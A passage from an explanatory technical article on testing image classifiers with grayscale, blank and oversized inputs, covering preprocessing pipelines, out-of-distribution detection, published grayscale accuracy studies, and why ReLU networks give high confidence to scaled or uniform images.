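# Testing image classifiers with grayscale, blank and oversized images

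## How a classifier receives an image and what an unusual input tests

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "zebra". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example photographs. The usual example set in research is ImageNet-1K, a collection of web photographs that people checked against 1,000 class names. Most are in colour and of moderate size. *Edge-case inputs* are valid image files that are rare or absent in the training data, such as a scan without colour, a frame from a camera with the lens cap on, or a satellite picture of several hundred megapixels.

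The *preprocessing pipeline* is the series of steps that turns an image file of any size and format into the array of numbers the network accepts. Many of the faults that edge-case inputs expose are in the pipeline rather than the network, so it helps to follow an ordinary photograph through it first.

### From file to label

Suppose the image classifier ResNet-50 is given a JPEG photograph of a goldfish, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. ResNet-50 is a network with about 25.6 million weights, and the open-source machine-learning library PyTorch distributes it ready for use. PyTorch's reference page for the network, *resnet50*, lists the steps for preparing an image for the original set of weights: resize to 256, crop the central 224 by 224 pixels, rescale the values to between 0 and 1, and normalise.

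Software first has to decode the file. JPEG stores colour as a brightness Y and two colour differences, Cb and Cr, and the decoder computes red, green and blue from them. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas that a common Python imaging library applies. For example, red is Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128). When Cb and Cr both equal 128, the colour terms are zero and red, green and blue all equal Y, so the pixel is grey. Decoding the goldfish image produces 4,000 × 3,000 × 3 = 36 million numbers between 0 and 255.

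The network's first layer takes three colour channels, which a colour photograph already has. A *single-channel file* holds only one brightness value per pixel, so the pipeline must copy that value into all three channels. A grayscale picture can also be stored as three channels with equal values, which looks the same on a screen but fits the network without copying. PyTorch's *Grayscale* documents a colour-removing step that can produce either form.

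Resizing then shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the proportions, so the goldfish picture becomes 341 by 256. The crop keeps the central 224 by 224 square. The result is a *tensor*, an array of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, whatever the original image's dimensions.

*Normalisation* puts these numbers on the scale that the network learned with. For each channel, the pipeline subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For an orange pixel on the fish's flank, with stored values of 200, 120 and 40, the arithmetic runs as follows:

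| Channel | Stored value | Divided by 255 | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 0.784 | 0.485 | 0.229 | 1.307 |
| Green | 120 | 0.471 | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.065 |
| Blue | 40 | 0.157 | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.107 |

A result near zero means an average amount of that colour. The values of ordinary photographs scatter around zero, while pure black and pure white are at the ends of the range, roughly −2 and +2.5.

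The network uses the tensor to compute one raw score, or *logit*, for each class. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the classifier had only three classes, tench, goldfish and great white shark, with logits of 2.0, 4.0 and 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 54.60 and 2.72, their sum is 64.71, and the probabilities are 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. The program returns "goldfish" with a *confidence* of 84.4%. Confidence is the largest softmax probability, which much of the literature calls the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

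Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level, which matters a good deal for blank images. Subtracting 3 from every logit in the example gives −1.0, 1.0 and −2.0 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax also cannot express "none of these", because the probabilities sum to 1 for any input and at least one class always has the highest probability.

With these steps, PyTorch reports a *top-1 accuracy* of 76.13% on ImageNet-1K, meaning that the highest-scoring class is correct for about three in four images. A newer set of weights for the same network reaches 80.86%, and its pipeline resizes to 232 pixels instead of 256. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* says there is "no standard way" to prepare an image, because the right preparation depends on how the model was trained.

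### Out-of-distribution inputs and how to reject them

Softmax always produces a winner, so a system needs an additional rule if it is to return no class for some images. Research on such rules uses the term *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for certain inputs, but definitions vary. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) applies it broadly to inputs that differ from the training samples, including blurred or darkened photographs of familiar objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) follows the narrower convention of OOD detection studies, in which an image is OOD if it contains none of the classes that the classifier knows, not even in the background. Under the narrower definition, a black frame is OOD but a grey photograph of a goldfish is not.

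An *OOD detector* is a score S(x) with a threshold τ. The system accepts image x for classification if S(x) is at least τ and rejects it otherwise. Confidence is the standard baseline score. Two common alternatives are the largest logit and the "energy", which is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. In the goldfish example, subtracting 3 from every logit leaves confidence at 0.844 but lowers the largest logit from 4.0 to 1.0 and the energy from 4.17 to 1.17, because these two scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Other detectors use the network's internal features, the numbers one layer before the logits, and typically measure how far they are from those of the training images.

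A higher threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ordinary photographs. To compare detectors fairly, Bitterwolf and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. This share is the *false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate*, and a lower share is better.

In an invented example, the two lowest confidences among twenty ordinary photographs are 0.31 and 0.42. A threshold of 0.42 accepts nineteen of the twenty, or 95%. Ten images without any known class receive 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.30, 0.35, 0.39, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.91. The last three clear the threshold, so the FPR is 30%. Real thresholds can be about as low. The threshold was 38% for the two networks whose errors Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a newer type of network). An image can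 therefore pass the detector with a confidence well below what would ordinarily be called high.

The measure also depends on choosing OOD images correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of several popular test sets, and 59.5% of those from one set, a collection of scenes, contained an ImageNet object. The evaluation counts an error when a detector correctly accepts such a picture. An all-black image cannot cause this problem because it contains no object, which is an advantage of very simple test inputs.

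How a system responds after rejecting an input depends on the application. It may call a person, switch to a safe state, or *abstain*, which means returning a reason instead of guessing a class. Abstaining works well enough for a photo archive but badly for other machines, such as Lohn's example of a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger when its input looks unfamiliar.

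### What a correct system should do

A test needs an *expected result*, which is what a correct system should do with the input. Grayscale, blank and oversized images have different expected results, so treating them all as "bad images" leads to bad tests.

A classifier should still label a grayscale photograph of a goldfish as a goldfish, even though colour helps distinguish goldfish from tench. A detector that rejects the photograph makes an error. Tasks in which colour defines the class are exceptions. For example, software that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones cannot classify a grayscale picture reliably and should abstain.

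A blank picture has no correct label unless the designers have made "blank" a class, as they might for a camera that checks whether a tray is empty. Without such a class, the network should abstain.

There is no sharp line between a photograph and a blank. Lohn darkened a thousand ImageNet photographs in ten steps, up to a shift of 220 on the 255-point brightness scale. If the software clips negative values to zero, only pixels that started brighter than 220 remain above black at the last step. At some point in such a series, the right response changes from keeping the label to abstaining, but no definition determines where. Lohn tested five networks, and their accuracy fell at different rates. Two older networks of one family were comparatively stable, while another network, InceptionV3, did poorly. A completely black image avoids the need to judge intermediate cases, but it tests only the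 end of the scale.

An oversized picture contains the same object as a smaller copy, so the label should again stay the same. The pipeline may also reject the file, provided it does so before the file exhausts the computer's memory. This can happen because the pipeline decodes a picture before resizing it, and a colour picture of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels fills 1.2 billion bytes before it is shrunk to the usual 150,528 numbers. PyTorch lists a minimum input size of one pixel by one for ResNet-50 but no maximum, so whoever runs the pipeline has to set the limit.

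### Three ways to fail

The most visible failure is a crash. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *Output shape doesn't match to broadcast shape*, a user's program stopped with an error during normalisation. The user was sure the images were in colour because they came straight from a camera. Another participant reproduced the error by passing a one-channel tensor to a normalisation step with three means and three standard deviations, and suggested that some of the images had loaded as grayscale. In *Loaded images do have 3 channels despite using Grayscale transformation*, the same error arose because the pipeline reduced each image to one channel and then normalised it with ImageNet's three means and three standard deviations. Using one mean and one standard deviation fixes that error, but a network built for three channels would then fail at its first layer. For such a network, it is better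 to repeat the single channel three times. *Convert grayscale images to RGB* does this in one line of code.

Even the library can return the wrong number of channels. Until ahmadsharif1 (2024), a contributor to PyTorch's code, corrected the error, a one-channel image came back with one channel when the caller had asked for three. Only a test with a single-channel image could have revealed this.

A wrong answer is harder to find when there is no error message. Suppose a decoder delivers the colours in the order blue, green, red, as the widely used library OpenCV does by default, and the network expects red first. The orange pixel from the table then enters normalisation as 40, 120, 200 and leaves it as −1.433, 0.065, 1.681, so the network receives a blue fish. The tensor still has the right shape, so the program keeps running. Li and colleagues distinguish wrong input dimensions, which produce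 an error message, from other mistakes in preparation, which produce "silent errors", where the evaluation runs but some of the predictions are incorrect.

The remaining failure is a confident answer for an image that has no correct label. A black frame passes through decoding, resizing and normalisation without error, the network computes logits, and the program prints a class and a percentage. Unlike a silent wrong answer, this failure can't be fixed by repairing the pipeline or improving the network's accuracy alone, because no better label exists. The system handles the frame correctly if the score is low enough for a detector to reject it, or if an earlier check catches it.

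Accuracy on an ordinary test set reveals none of these failures. Lohn points out that such a set is almost always drawn at random from the same samples as the training data, so inputs missing from one are missing from the other. A few unusual inputs would barely change the average. If ten of 10,000 test photographs are grey, and a classifier is right on 76% of the colour ones and none of the grey ones, its accuracy is less than 0.08 percentage points below 76%. A set in which every image has a correct label cannot include blank pictures, and abstaining does not count as a correct answer. When a file causes a crash, the person running the evaluation usually repairs or deletes the file and starts again.

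But rare inputs do occur in use. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day, so if one in 100,000 is black, the classifier receives eight or nine black frames daily.

### Simple inputs and adversarial examples

Grayscale, blank and oversized images differ from *adversarial examples*. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an ordinary photograph x and searches for a small change δ such that the network assigns x + δ to a different class. The change counts as small if its size, written ‖δ‖, is below a limit ε. Under one common measure of size, no value in the image changes by more than ε, and a person looking at the two pictures notices no difference. The attacker runs the search against a particular model, and the result depends on that model.

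Making a grayscale, blank or oversized test picture requires no search for an input that fools the classifier. The tester can prepare the file before the classifier exists and reuse it on any other, and the picture usually differs obviously from an ordinary photograph. Good results on such pictures are therefore not evidence that a classifier resists attack. Failures on them are in one way easier to fix. Lohn observes that defences against adversarial examples often fail once the attacker changes method, whereas snow does not adapt to a classifier. A lens cap does not either, and a pipeline that handles a single-channel file correctly will keep doing so until somebody changes the pipeline.

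## Photographs with the colour removed

Networks trained on colour photographs often mislabel grey ones, and published accuracy losses range from under one percentage point to more than twenty. Much of this range comes from differences in what the tests measured. Some researchers showed grey pictures to a colour-trained network, others first trained a new network on grey pictures, and some accepted "dog" as a correct answer for any breed.

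### What the conversion removes

The usual conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, give the formula:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights add up to 1, so a pixel that is already grey keeps its value. Quite different colours can end up as the same grey:

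| Pixel | R, G, B | Weighted sum | Grey value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200, 30, 30 | 59.8 + 17.6 + 3.4 = 80.8 | 81 |
| Green | 30, 117, 30 | 9.0 + 68.7 + 3.4 = 81.1 | 81 |

If a red berry and the green leaf behind it convert to the same shade of grey, the image loses the berry's outline as well as its colour, so the network can use neither.

De and Pedersen's *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* instead makes grey pictures by setting the saturation to zero in the HSV colour space, which describes a colour by hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue channels, so the red pixel becomes 200, the green one becomes 117, and the berry stays visible. But it would disappear against a light grey stone of (200, 200, 200). Two "grayscale" accuracies can therefore be measured on noticeably different pictures.

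A grey picture normally enters the network as three equal channels. Each filter in the first layer has separate weights for red, green and blue, and it adds up the weighted channels. If all three hold the same value x, the result is

w_R·x + w_G·x + w_B·x = (w_R + w_G + w_B)·x

and only the total of the weights matters. Consider a very simple filter that compares red with green, with weights of +1, −1 and 0. After normalisation, it responds to the red pixel with 2.82 and to the green pixel with −1.62. After conversion to grey, it responds to both with −0.11. The response is not exactly zero because normalisation uses a different mean and standard deviation for each channel, but it stays between −0.08 and −0.18 at any brightness.

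In a grayscale photograph, filters that compare colours produce an almost constant output, while filters that detect edges with similar weights in all three channels work as before. The later layers learned to use the outputs of both together. Accuracy can fall because the photograph lacks colour information, or because these layers receive a combination of signals that colour photographs rarely produce.

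### Nine networks tested in grey

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) provide an unusually useful comparison, although grayscale was only part of their work. They studied event cameras, whose pixels record changes in brightness but not colour, and asked what a network designed for ordinary photographs would learn from the recordings.

Their method was knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher was a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which other researchers had trained on event recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. Each recording has a colour original, so during training the teacher received the recording and the student, also a ResNet-34, received the photograph. The student minimised

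L = (1 − α)·CE + α·T²·KL

CE penalises a low probability for the correct label, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Dividing the logits by the temperature T = 3 before softmax makes the probabilities less extreme. The main student used α = 0.2. A second student used α = 1 and learned from the teacher without labels. The baseline used α = 0, which is ordinary training.

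For comparison, Kihara and colleagues trained three students with other teachers and three networks with existing methods for making classifiers more robust. They then tested all nine on the ImageNet validation photographs, in colour and in grayscale:

| Network | Colour (%) | Grayscale (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.90 | 62.45 | 11.45 |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.70 | 64.64 | 5.06 |
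| Event teacher only | 53.50 | 52.58 | 0.92 |
| Colour teacher and labels | 74.72 | 62.97 | 11.75 |
| Grayscale teacher and labels | 74.60 | 69.51 | 5.09 |
| Black-and-white teacher and labels | 64.81 | 56.20 | 8.61 |
| Adversarial training | 66.02 | 49.50 | 16.52 |
| Training with random noise | 74.35 | 63.32 | 11.03 |
| Training with added stylised pictures | 72.18 | 62.53 | 9.65 |

Removing the colour lowers the baseline's accuracy from 73.9% to 62.4% and the main event student's from 69.7% to 64.6%. The student is 2.2 points better than the baseline on grey pictures and 4.2 points worse on colour ones. On a mixture of the two, the student gives more correct answers overall only if more than about two thirds of the pictures are grey.

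A network can lose little accuracy when colour is removed and still be a poor choice. The student without labels loses less than one point, but its 52.6% on grey pictures is almost ten points below the baseline's.

The student with a grayscale teacher has the best grayscale accuracy. The fairest comparison is with the student that had a colour teacher, because the two shared the same training settings. The student with the grayscale teacher scored 6.5 points higher on grayscale pictures and 0.1 points lower on colour ones. It also scored 4.9 points higher than the main event student on both kinds of picture. Kihara and colleagues wanted to analyse what a network learns from event data, and they did not tune for accuracy. But these results give someone who only wants a classifier for grayscale photographs no reason to use an event camera.

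Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, gave the worst grayscale result, about 13 points below the baseline. Kihara and colleagues attribute this to distorted features that become apparent once colour is missing. But the network was already 7.9 points behind on colour pictures, so removing colour accounts for only about 5 of the 13 points. The network still lost 16.5 points when colour was removed, the largest drop in the table. The result does not isolate the effect of the adversarial examples, because the training also ran for 50 passes through the data instead of 120 and left out a set of random picture changes that can include changes of colour strength.

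The stylised pictures are ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which destroys their usual textures and pushes a network trained on them to rely on shape. When shape and texture conflicted, both this network and the adversarially trained one classified by shape more often than the baseline did, but neither beat the baseline on grey pictures by more than a tenth of a point. Relying more on shape evidently does not make a network independent of colour.

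All the student networks used the same random seed, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. The gap between losing 5 points and losing 11 is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Missing colour and wrong colour

Rotating the hue changes every colour in a picture without removing any. An orange goldfish becomes green, then blue, then purple as the angle grows. Unlike grayscale, which removes a clue, hue rotation gives the network a misleading one, as swapping the colour channels does.

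Kihara and colleagues rotated the hue in ten steps of 36 degrees, starting from zero, and report average accuracies of 61.8% for the baseline and 65.4% for the main event student. These averages include the unrotated pictures. Without them, the student's average is about 64.9%, almost the same as its grayscale accuracy. The baseline's is about 60.5%, two points below its grayscale accuracy, so wrong colour hurts the baseline slightly more than missing colour does.

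Hue rotation also changes brightness, so it does not test colour alone. Rotating the red pixel (200, 30, 30) by 120 degrees gives (30, 200, 30), which raises its grey value from 81 to 130. Such changes strengthen some edges and weaken others.

The effect depends heavily on the network. Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, tested five networks on images whose hue was shifted in steps of 10 degrees. Averaged over all shifts, relative performance fell by 41.5% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, but by only 11.3% for ResNet-50. The average fall across the five networks was 22.28%. Most of the drop occurred within the first 30 degrees, and performance levelled off at around 80. Changing the saturation reduced performance by only 4.0% on average, but this altered the strength of the colour and cannot be compared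 directly with removing it.

A strong colour cast lowers accuracy far more than removing colour does. A ResNet that De and Pedersen tested correctly classified 78.3% of the original pictures and 67.4% of those without saturation. When they set the red and green channels to zero, leaving the pictures blue, it classified 18.6% correctly. It assigned many of the blue pictures to underwater classes such as jellyfish, or to night scenes.

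Goodman and Wei sent altered versions of 100 cat photographs to the commercial image classifiers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and counted a failure whenever the top label was not "cat". The alterations were two kinds of noise, rotation, and a colour change that kept only blue, only green or only red, or turned the picture grey. They report failure rates of 54% for Amazon and 98% to 100% for the others, but these rates cover all the alterations, not grayscale alone. Microsoft's service recognised only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats, so the alterations explain much less of its failure rate. The test is seven years old, and the services may have changed since then.

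### Does the task need colour, or only the network?

Testing a colour-trained network on grey pictures shows whether that network relies on colour. Finding out whether the task itself needs colour requires training a network on grey pictures and testing how well it performs.

*Pre-Training on Grayscale ImageNet Improves Medical Image Classification* (Xie and Richmond, 2018) reports that training the Inception-V3 network on grayscale ImageNet pictures caused no significant loss in ImageNet accuracy. Xie and Richmond concluded that colour is not critical for classifying natural images.

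Funt and Zhu (2018), in *Does Colour Really Matter?*, compared a full-colour ResNet-50 classifier with a grayscale one and reported an increase in error of "only 12%". If that is a relative increase, an error rate of 24% would become about 27%. If it means percentage points, the error rate would rise to 36%, a loss close to that of Kihara's baseline without any grayscale training. In some of the pictures that only the colour classifier got right, the object's own colour was crucial. But colour seemed perhaps even more important for separating an object from its background and for judging which object was in front, as with the berry on the leaf.

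In the 2026 figures, the baseline lost 11.5 points on grey pictures, and the student with the grayscale teacher scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on those same pictures. So at least 7 of the 11.5 points were avoidable and came from how the baseline had learned. Better training might recover some of the remaining 4.4 points too. For ImageNet as a whole, colour helps somewhat, but ordinary networks rely on it considerably more than the task requires.

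Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, developed a way to measure this reliance. They suppress one kind of information at a time and divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy on the original pictures. Grayscale suppresses colour, smoothing suppresses texture, and cutting the picture into a grid of tiles and shuffling them suppresses shape. A ratio near 1 means the network hardly needed the suppressed information.

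For a ResNet-50 with basic training, the ratio was 0.924 without colour, 0.795 without texture and 0.276 after shuffling a six-by-six grid. More modern training raised the grayscale ratio to 0.948. The small MobileNetV3 had a grayscale ratio of 0.859, while CLIP ViT, which was trained on pictures with captions, reached 0.984. Twenty people who took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second, scored 0.999 without colour.

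The baseline of Kihara and colleagues has a lower ratio, 62.45 / 73.90 = 0.845, probably because Burgert and colleagues used an easier test. Their test had only 16 broad categories and mostly used pictures that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. Colour may help a network tell one bird species from another, but in this test the network only had to recognise that the picture showed a bird.

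Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, wanted to test networks with noisy grey pictures, so they first checked whether removing colour and lowering contrast did much harm without the noise. They compared 88 networks on colour pictures, grey pictures and grey pictures with 20% of the original contrast. They describe the change as very small, but only for the 76 networks that stayed above 50% accuracy on the low-contrast pictures. The 12 they left out included AlexNet and three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. This test also used 16 broad categories, so it would miss most confusions between similar classes.

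Suppression is an imperfect measure of what information a network uses, because a grey picture both lacks colour and is unfamiliar to a network that saw few grey pictures in training. The ratio combines these two effects. A high ratio also does not prove that a network ignores colour, since shape may be enough when colour is absent.

Reliance on colour also varies between classes in ways that the type of object does not predict. Burgert and colleagues examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately and found that 94.2% depended more on local shape than on colour. Those that relied unusually strongly on colour included ladle, coffeepot, chain and sunglass. None of these objects has a defining colour, so the reliance probably comes from regularities in the training photographs, such as typical materials or backgrounds. A tester who checks only classes with a defining colour, such as goldfish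 and lemon, would miss them.

### Single-channel, 16-bit, palette and transparent files

The tests above all supplied pictures in a form the network could accept. A single-channel file first tests whether the pipeline can handle it. Such files occur in ordinary datasets. De and Pedersen, for example, excluded about 900 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures because they had no colour.

The channel-count error described earlier stops the program, so somebody notices it. Automatic expansion to three channels is harder to check because it always produces the right shape.

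Many array libraries automatically expand a one-channel image to three channels when three channel means are subtracted from it. This is harmless because the result is identical to copying the channel first and normalising afterwards. But if the software puts the grey values into the red channel and fills green and blue with zeros, the network receives a red picture. De and Pedersen tested a close equivalent by keeping only the original red channel, and their ResNet's accuracy fell to 43.3%. Another mistake is to stack three separate grey scans as one colour picture. The tensor has the right number of channels, but coloured fringes appear wherever the scans differ.

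Scanners and medical devices often store 16 bits per pixel, so values run from 0 to 65,535 instead of 0 to 255. Dividing by the usual 255 then gives values of up to 257, when the network's inputs should be at most 1. If the software instead clips everything above 255, more than 99% of the brightness range turns white. The correct divisor for a full 16-bit range is 65,535, but some devices store 12-bit measurements, with a maximum of 4,095, in 16-bit files. Dividing those by 65,535 gives at most about 0.06, so the picture is almost black.

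A palette file, such as a GIF, also holds one number per pixel, but the number is a position in a table of colours. Entry 7 might be the red of the berry and entry 8 a pale blue. Software that mistakes these positions for brightness gives those two colours nearly the same shade of grey, and gives other colours that are similar very different shades. Parts of the outline may survive, so the network can return a plausible but wrong label.

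Files with transparency add a channel, called alpha, that states how opaque each pixel is. A colour file then has four channels and a grey one has two, and either can cause a channel-count error. Deleting the alpha channel removes the error but may reveal colours that the file stored under its transparent areas. A black drawing on a transparent background often has black stored there too, and the result is a completely black picture. To avoid this, the pipeline has to blend each pixel with a chosen background B:

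result = a·C + (1 − a)·B

where C is the stored colour and a is the opacity from 0 to 1. With a white background, the drawing appears as intended.

One photograph is enough to test all of this except the blending, which requires a drawing with transparent areas. The tester converts the photograph to grey, saves it as a three-channel file, a single-channel file, a 16-bit file, a palette file and a file with a fully opaque alpha channel, and compares the tensors the pipeline produces. If the formats are lossless, the tensors should agree except for rounding. The test needs no network or labels.

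### Remedies and their cost

The easiest remedy is grayscale augmentation, which turns a random share of the training photographs grey. Goodman and Wei applied it with a probability of one half, along with random rotation and other changes, to train a network with four classes: tench, goldfish, white shark and cat. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. The validation set had 200 pictures, so the drop amounts to two pictures, and any of the changes could have caused it. Accuracy on the single-colour and grey pictures rose from 40% to 80%, but this result also relied on a filter and a grayscale conversion before classification.

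Mertens and colleagues retrained three networks on pictures with random shifts in hue and saturation. Predictions became 12% to 19% more stable under hue shifts, and the networks kept their ImageNet accuracy. They also conclude that sensitivity to colour appears to be inherent in a network's architecture, but this does not fit well with the retraining result, since changing the training pictures reduced the sensitivity while the architecture stayed the same. They did not report results for fully grey pictures.

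Training only on grey pictures makes sense when every input will be grey. After pre-training on grey ImageNet pictures, Xie and Richmond's network learned to classify chest X-rays faster and more accurately than one pre-trained on colour pictures. Grey-only training is a poor choice for mixed inputs, because the pipeline would have to convert every colour photograph to grey. That would lower accuracy on the colour photographs by about five points, judging by the student with the grayscale teacher, which scored 74.6% in colour and 69.5% in grey.

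That student offers the best measured compromise, losing only 0.1 points on colour pictures, but it requires training two networks instead of one. The distillation step also used grey pictures, so part of the benefit may come simply from seeing them, and plain grayscale augmentation might achieve much of it. Kihara and colleagues did not test that. Distillation from event recordings loses far more on colour pictures, between 3.1 and 13.1 points across the five architectures they tried.

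Larger and better-trained networks also lose less accuracy without any special treatment. When De and Pedersen removed saturation, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 32.6%, EfficientNet-B0's from 76.8% to 66.5%, and the much larger EfficientNet-B7's from 84.8% to 79.7%.

None of these remedies helps when colour decides the label. De and Pedersen give the example of plant disease, where a slight change of colour may be the symptom. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of their medical datasets, which included skin lesions, blood cells and stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grayscale. Performance also fell noticeably on satellite and aerial images, probably because colour helps to distinguish types of land.

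For such tasks, grayscale augmentation can do harm. The network is trained on grey leaves labelled "diseased" and "healthy" when the grey picture may no longer show the difference, so it learns to guess from whatever else is in the frame. The classifier should instead abstain on grey pictures. The pipeline can recognise most of them by checking that the three channels match at every pixel, with a small tolerance for the faint tints that scanning and compression leave.

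## Black, white and grey images given to ImageNet classifiers

In a *uniform image*, all pixels have the same value. A covered lens, a failed sensor or severe overexposure can produce one. To abstain on such images, a classifier needs a score that separates them from ordinary photographs. Plain confidence does this well on the networks discussed below. With two other scores that are often better at detecting unfamiliar objects, some of the same networks accept every black, white and grey image.

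### Uniform images as tensors

With the usual ImageNet means and standard deviations, uniform images enter the network as these values, repeated at every pixel:

| Input | Stored R, G, B | Normalised R, G, B |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Middle grey | 128, 128, 128 | 0.07, 0.21, 0.43 |
| White | 255, 255, 255 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |
| All-zero tensor | about 124, 116, 104 | 0, 0, 0 |

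The input in the last row is easy to mislabel as black. A tensor of zeros passed straight to the network represents a slightly warm grey, because zero after normalisation means the average colour of the training photographs. To test black, the tester has to set the pixels to zero before normalisation. A result for one of these inputs does not carry over to the others, so black, white and grey need separate tests.

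The values also depend on the network. Some networks use a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 to normalize every channel, so black becomes −1, white becomes +1 and an all-zero tensor represents middle grey. Using a black image file avoids the problem because each network's own pipeline converts it to the right values.

### What a network computes from a single colour

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the tensor. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant called a bias. In a uniform image the numbers under the filter are the same everywhere, so the result is

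output = S_R·v_R + S_G·v_G + S_B·v_B + b

where v_R, v_G and v_B are the normalised colour values, S_R is the sum of the filter's weights for red (and likewise for green and blue), and b is the bias.

A filter that finds vertical edges in the red channel can have three rows of weights −1, 0 and +1. These weights sum to zero, so the filter outputs only its bias, whether the image is black, white or grey. A blurring filter with nine weights of 1/9 has a sum of 1, so it outputs the red value plus the bias. Only filters that respond to overall colour, therefore, give outputs that differ between these images.

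Each filter produces one number repeated across the whole image, so the next layer also receives a uniform input. Steps between layers, such as ReLU and batch normalisation, keep it uniform. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and batch normalisation scales and shifts values by constants that stay fixed after training. The same holds for each layer up to the logits.

The border is an exception because filters there extend beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. The network adds these zeros after normalisation, so the first layer processes a black image as if it were a black square on a grey background. At the left border, the edge filter has zeros under its left column and −2.12 under its right column. It outputs 3 × (−2.12) = −6.36 plus the bias, instead of the bias alone. The all-zero tensor has no such edge in the first layer, which is another reason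 not to use it in place of black. Later layers spread the border's effect inwards, and in ResNet-50 it reaches the centre well before the last layer.

Even so, once the network and the input size are fixed, the logits for a uniform image depend only on its three colour values. This also holds for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds learned numbers that encode the patch's position. In a uniform image, the patches differ only in position.

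A folder of 400 black files of different sizes contains only one test, because the pipeline turns them all into the same tensor. A tester can cover every shade of grey, because an 8-bit file can hold only 256 shades and a classifier can process that many images quickly.

This argument doesn't determine which class the classifier will predict or how confidently. The logits for a black image come from weights and biases that training adjusted to fit other images.

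### A one-class model and a lens cap

A model's confidence can be known in advance when it is trained on a single object. In *Edge impulse trained model shows 100% prediction accuracy*, a post on the forum of OpenMV, which makes small programmable cameras, Matthew described a model that reported 100% for any image, even with the lens cap on. He had trained it on 100 pictures of one object, at 48 by 48 pixels, using Edge Impulse, a service for building small models.

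The reply on the forum was that a model with one class assigns everything to that class. The softmax formula shows why the figure is exactly 100%. With a single logit z, the probability is

e^z / e^z = 1

whatever the value of z. The number contains no information about the image, and more photographs of the object would not change it.

The reply recommended adding a background class. With two classes, the object's probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the object's logit minus the background's logit, so it can now fall below one half. The background class solves the lens-cap problem only if the network gives a black frame a higher logit for background than for the object. If the background pictures show only rooms and tables, training does nothing to ensure this. Adding some covered-lens frames to the background class is the obvious precaution.

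An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, so its confidence can be as low as 0.1%, when it gives every class the same probability. The softmax function therefore allows low confidence on a black image, but the network may not produce it.

### Why the ReLU confidence theorem does not settle the matter

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published *Deep neural networks are easily fooled*, which presented pictures that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with high confidence. They found these pictures by searching for inputs that raised the networks' confidence, much as an attacker searches for an adversarial example. Their result therefore does not show that a picture chosen without a search, such as a black frame, would also receive high confidence.

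Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result. It applies to networks whose layers are linear operations combined with ReLU (or its variant, leaky ReLU) and with max or average pooling. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

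f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k

The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights v_k within a region. Then, for almost any input x, if x is multiplied by a factor α that grows without limit, the probability the network gives to some class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and a normally trained network seems unlikely to violate it everywhere.

In the proof, the scaled input αx moves away from the origin along a straight line as α increases. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, αx eventually stays in one. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, so as α grows, the logit of the class with the largest v_k·x eventually exceeds all the others by an increasing margin. "Almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_k·x.

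Suppose three classes have v_k·x values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and all the constants are zero. The confidence is 40% at α = 1, 87% at α = 10, and above 99.99% at α = 50. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature before softmax does not stop the confidence from rising towards 100%, because a large enough α cancels the division.

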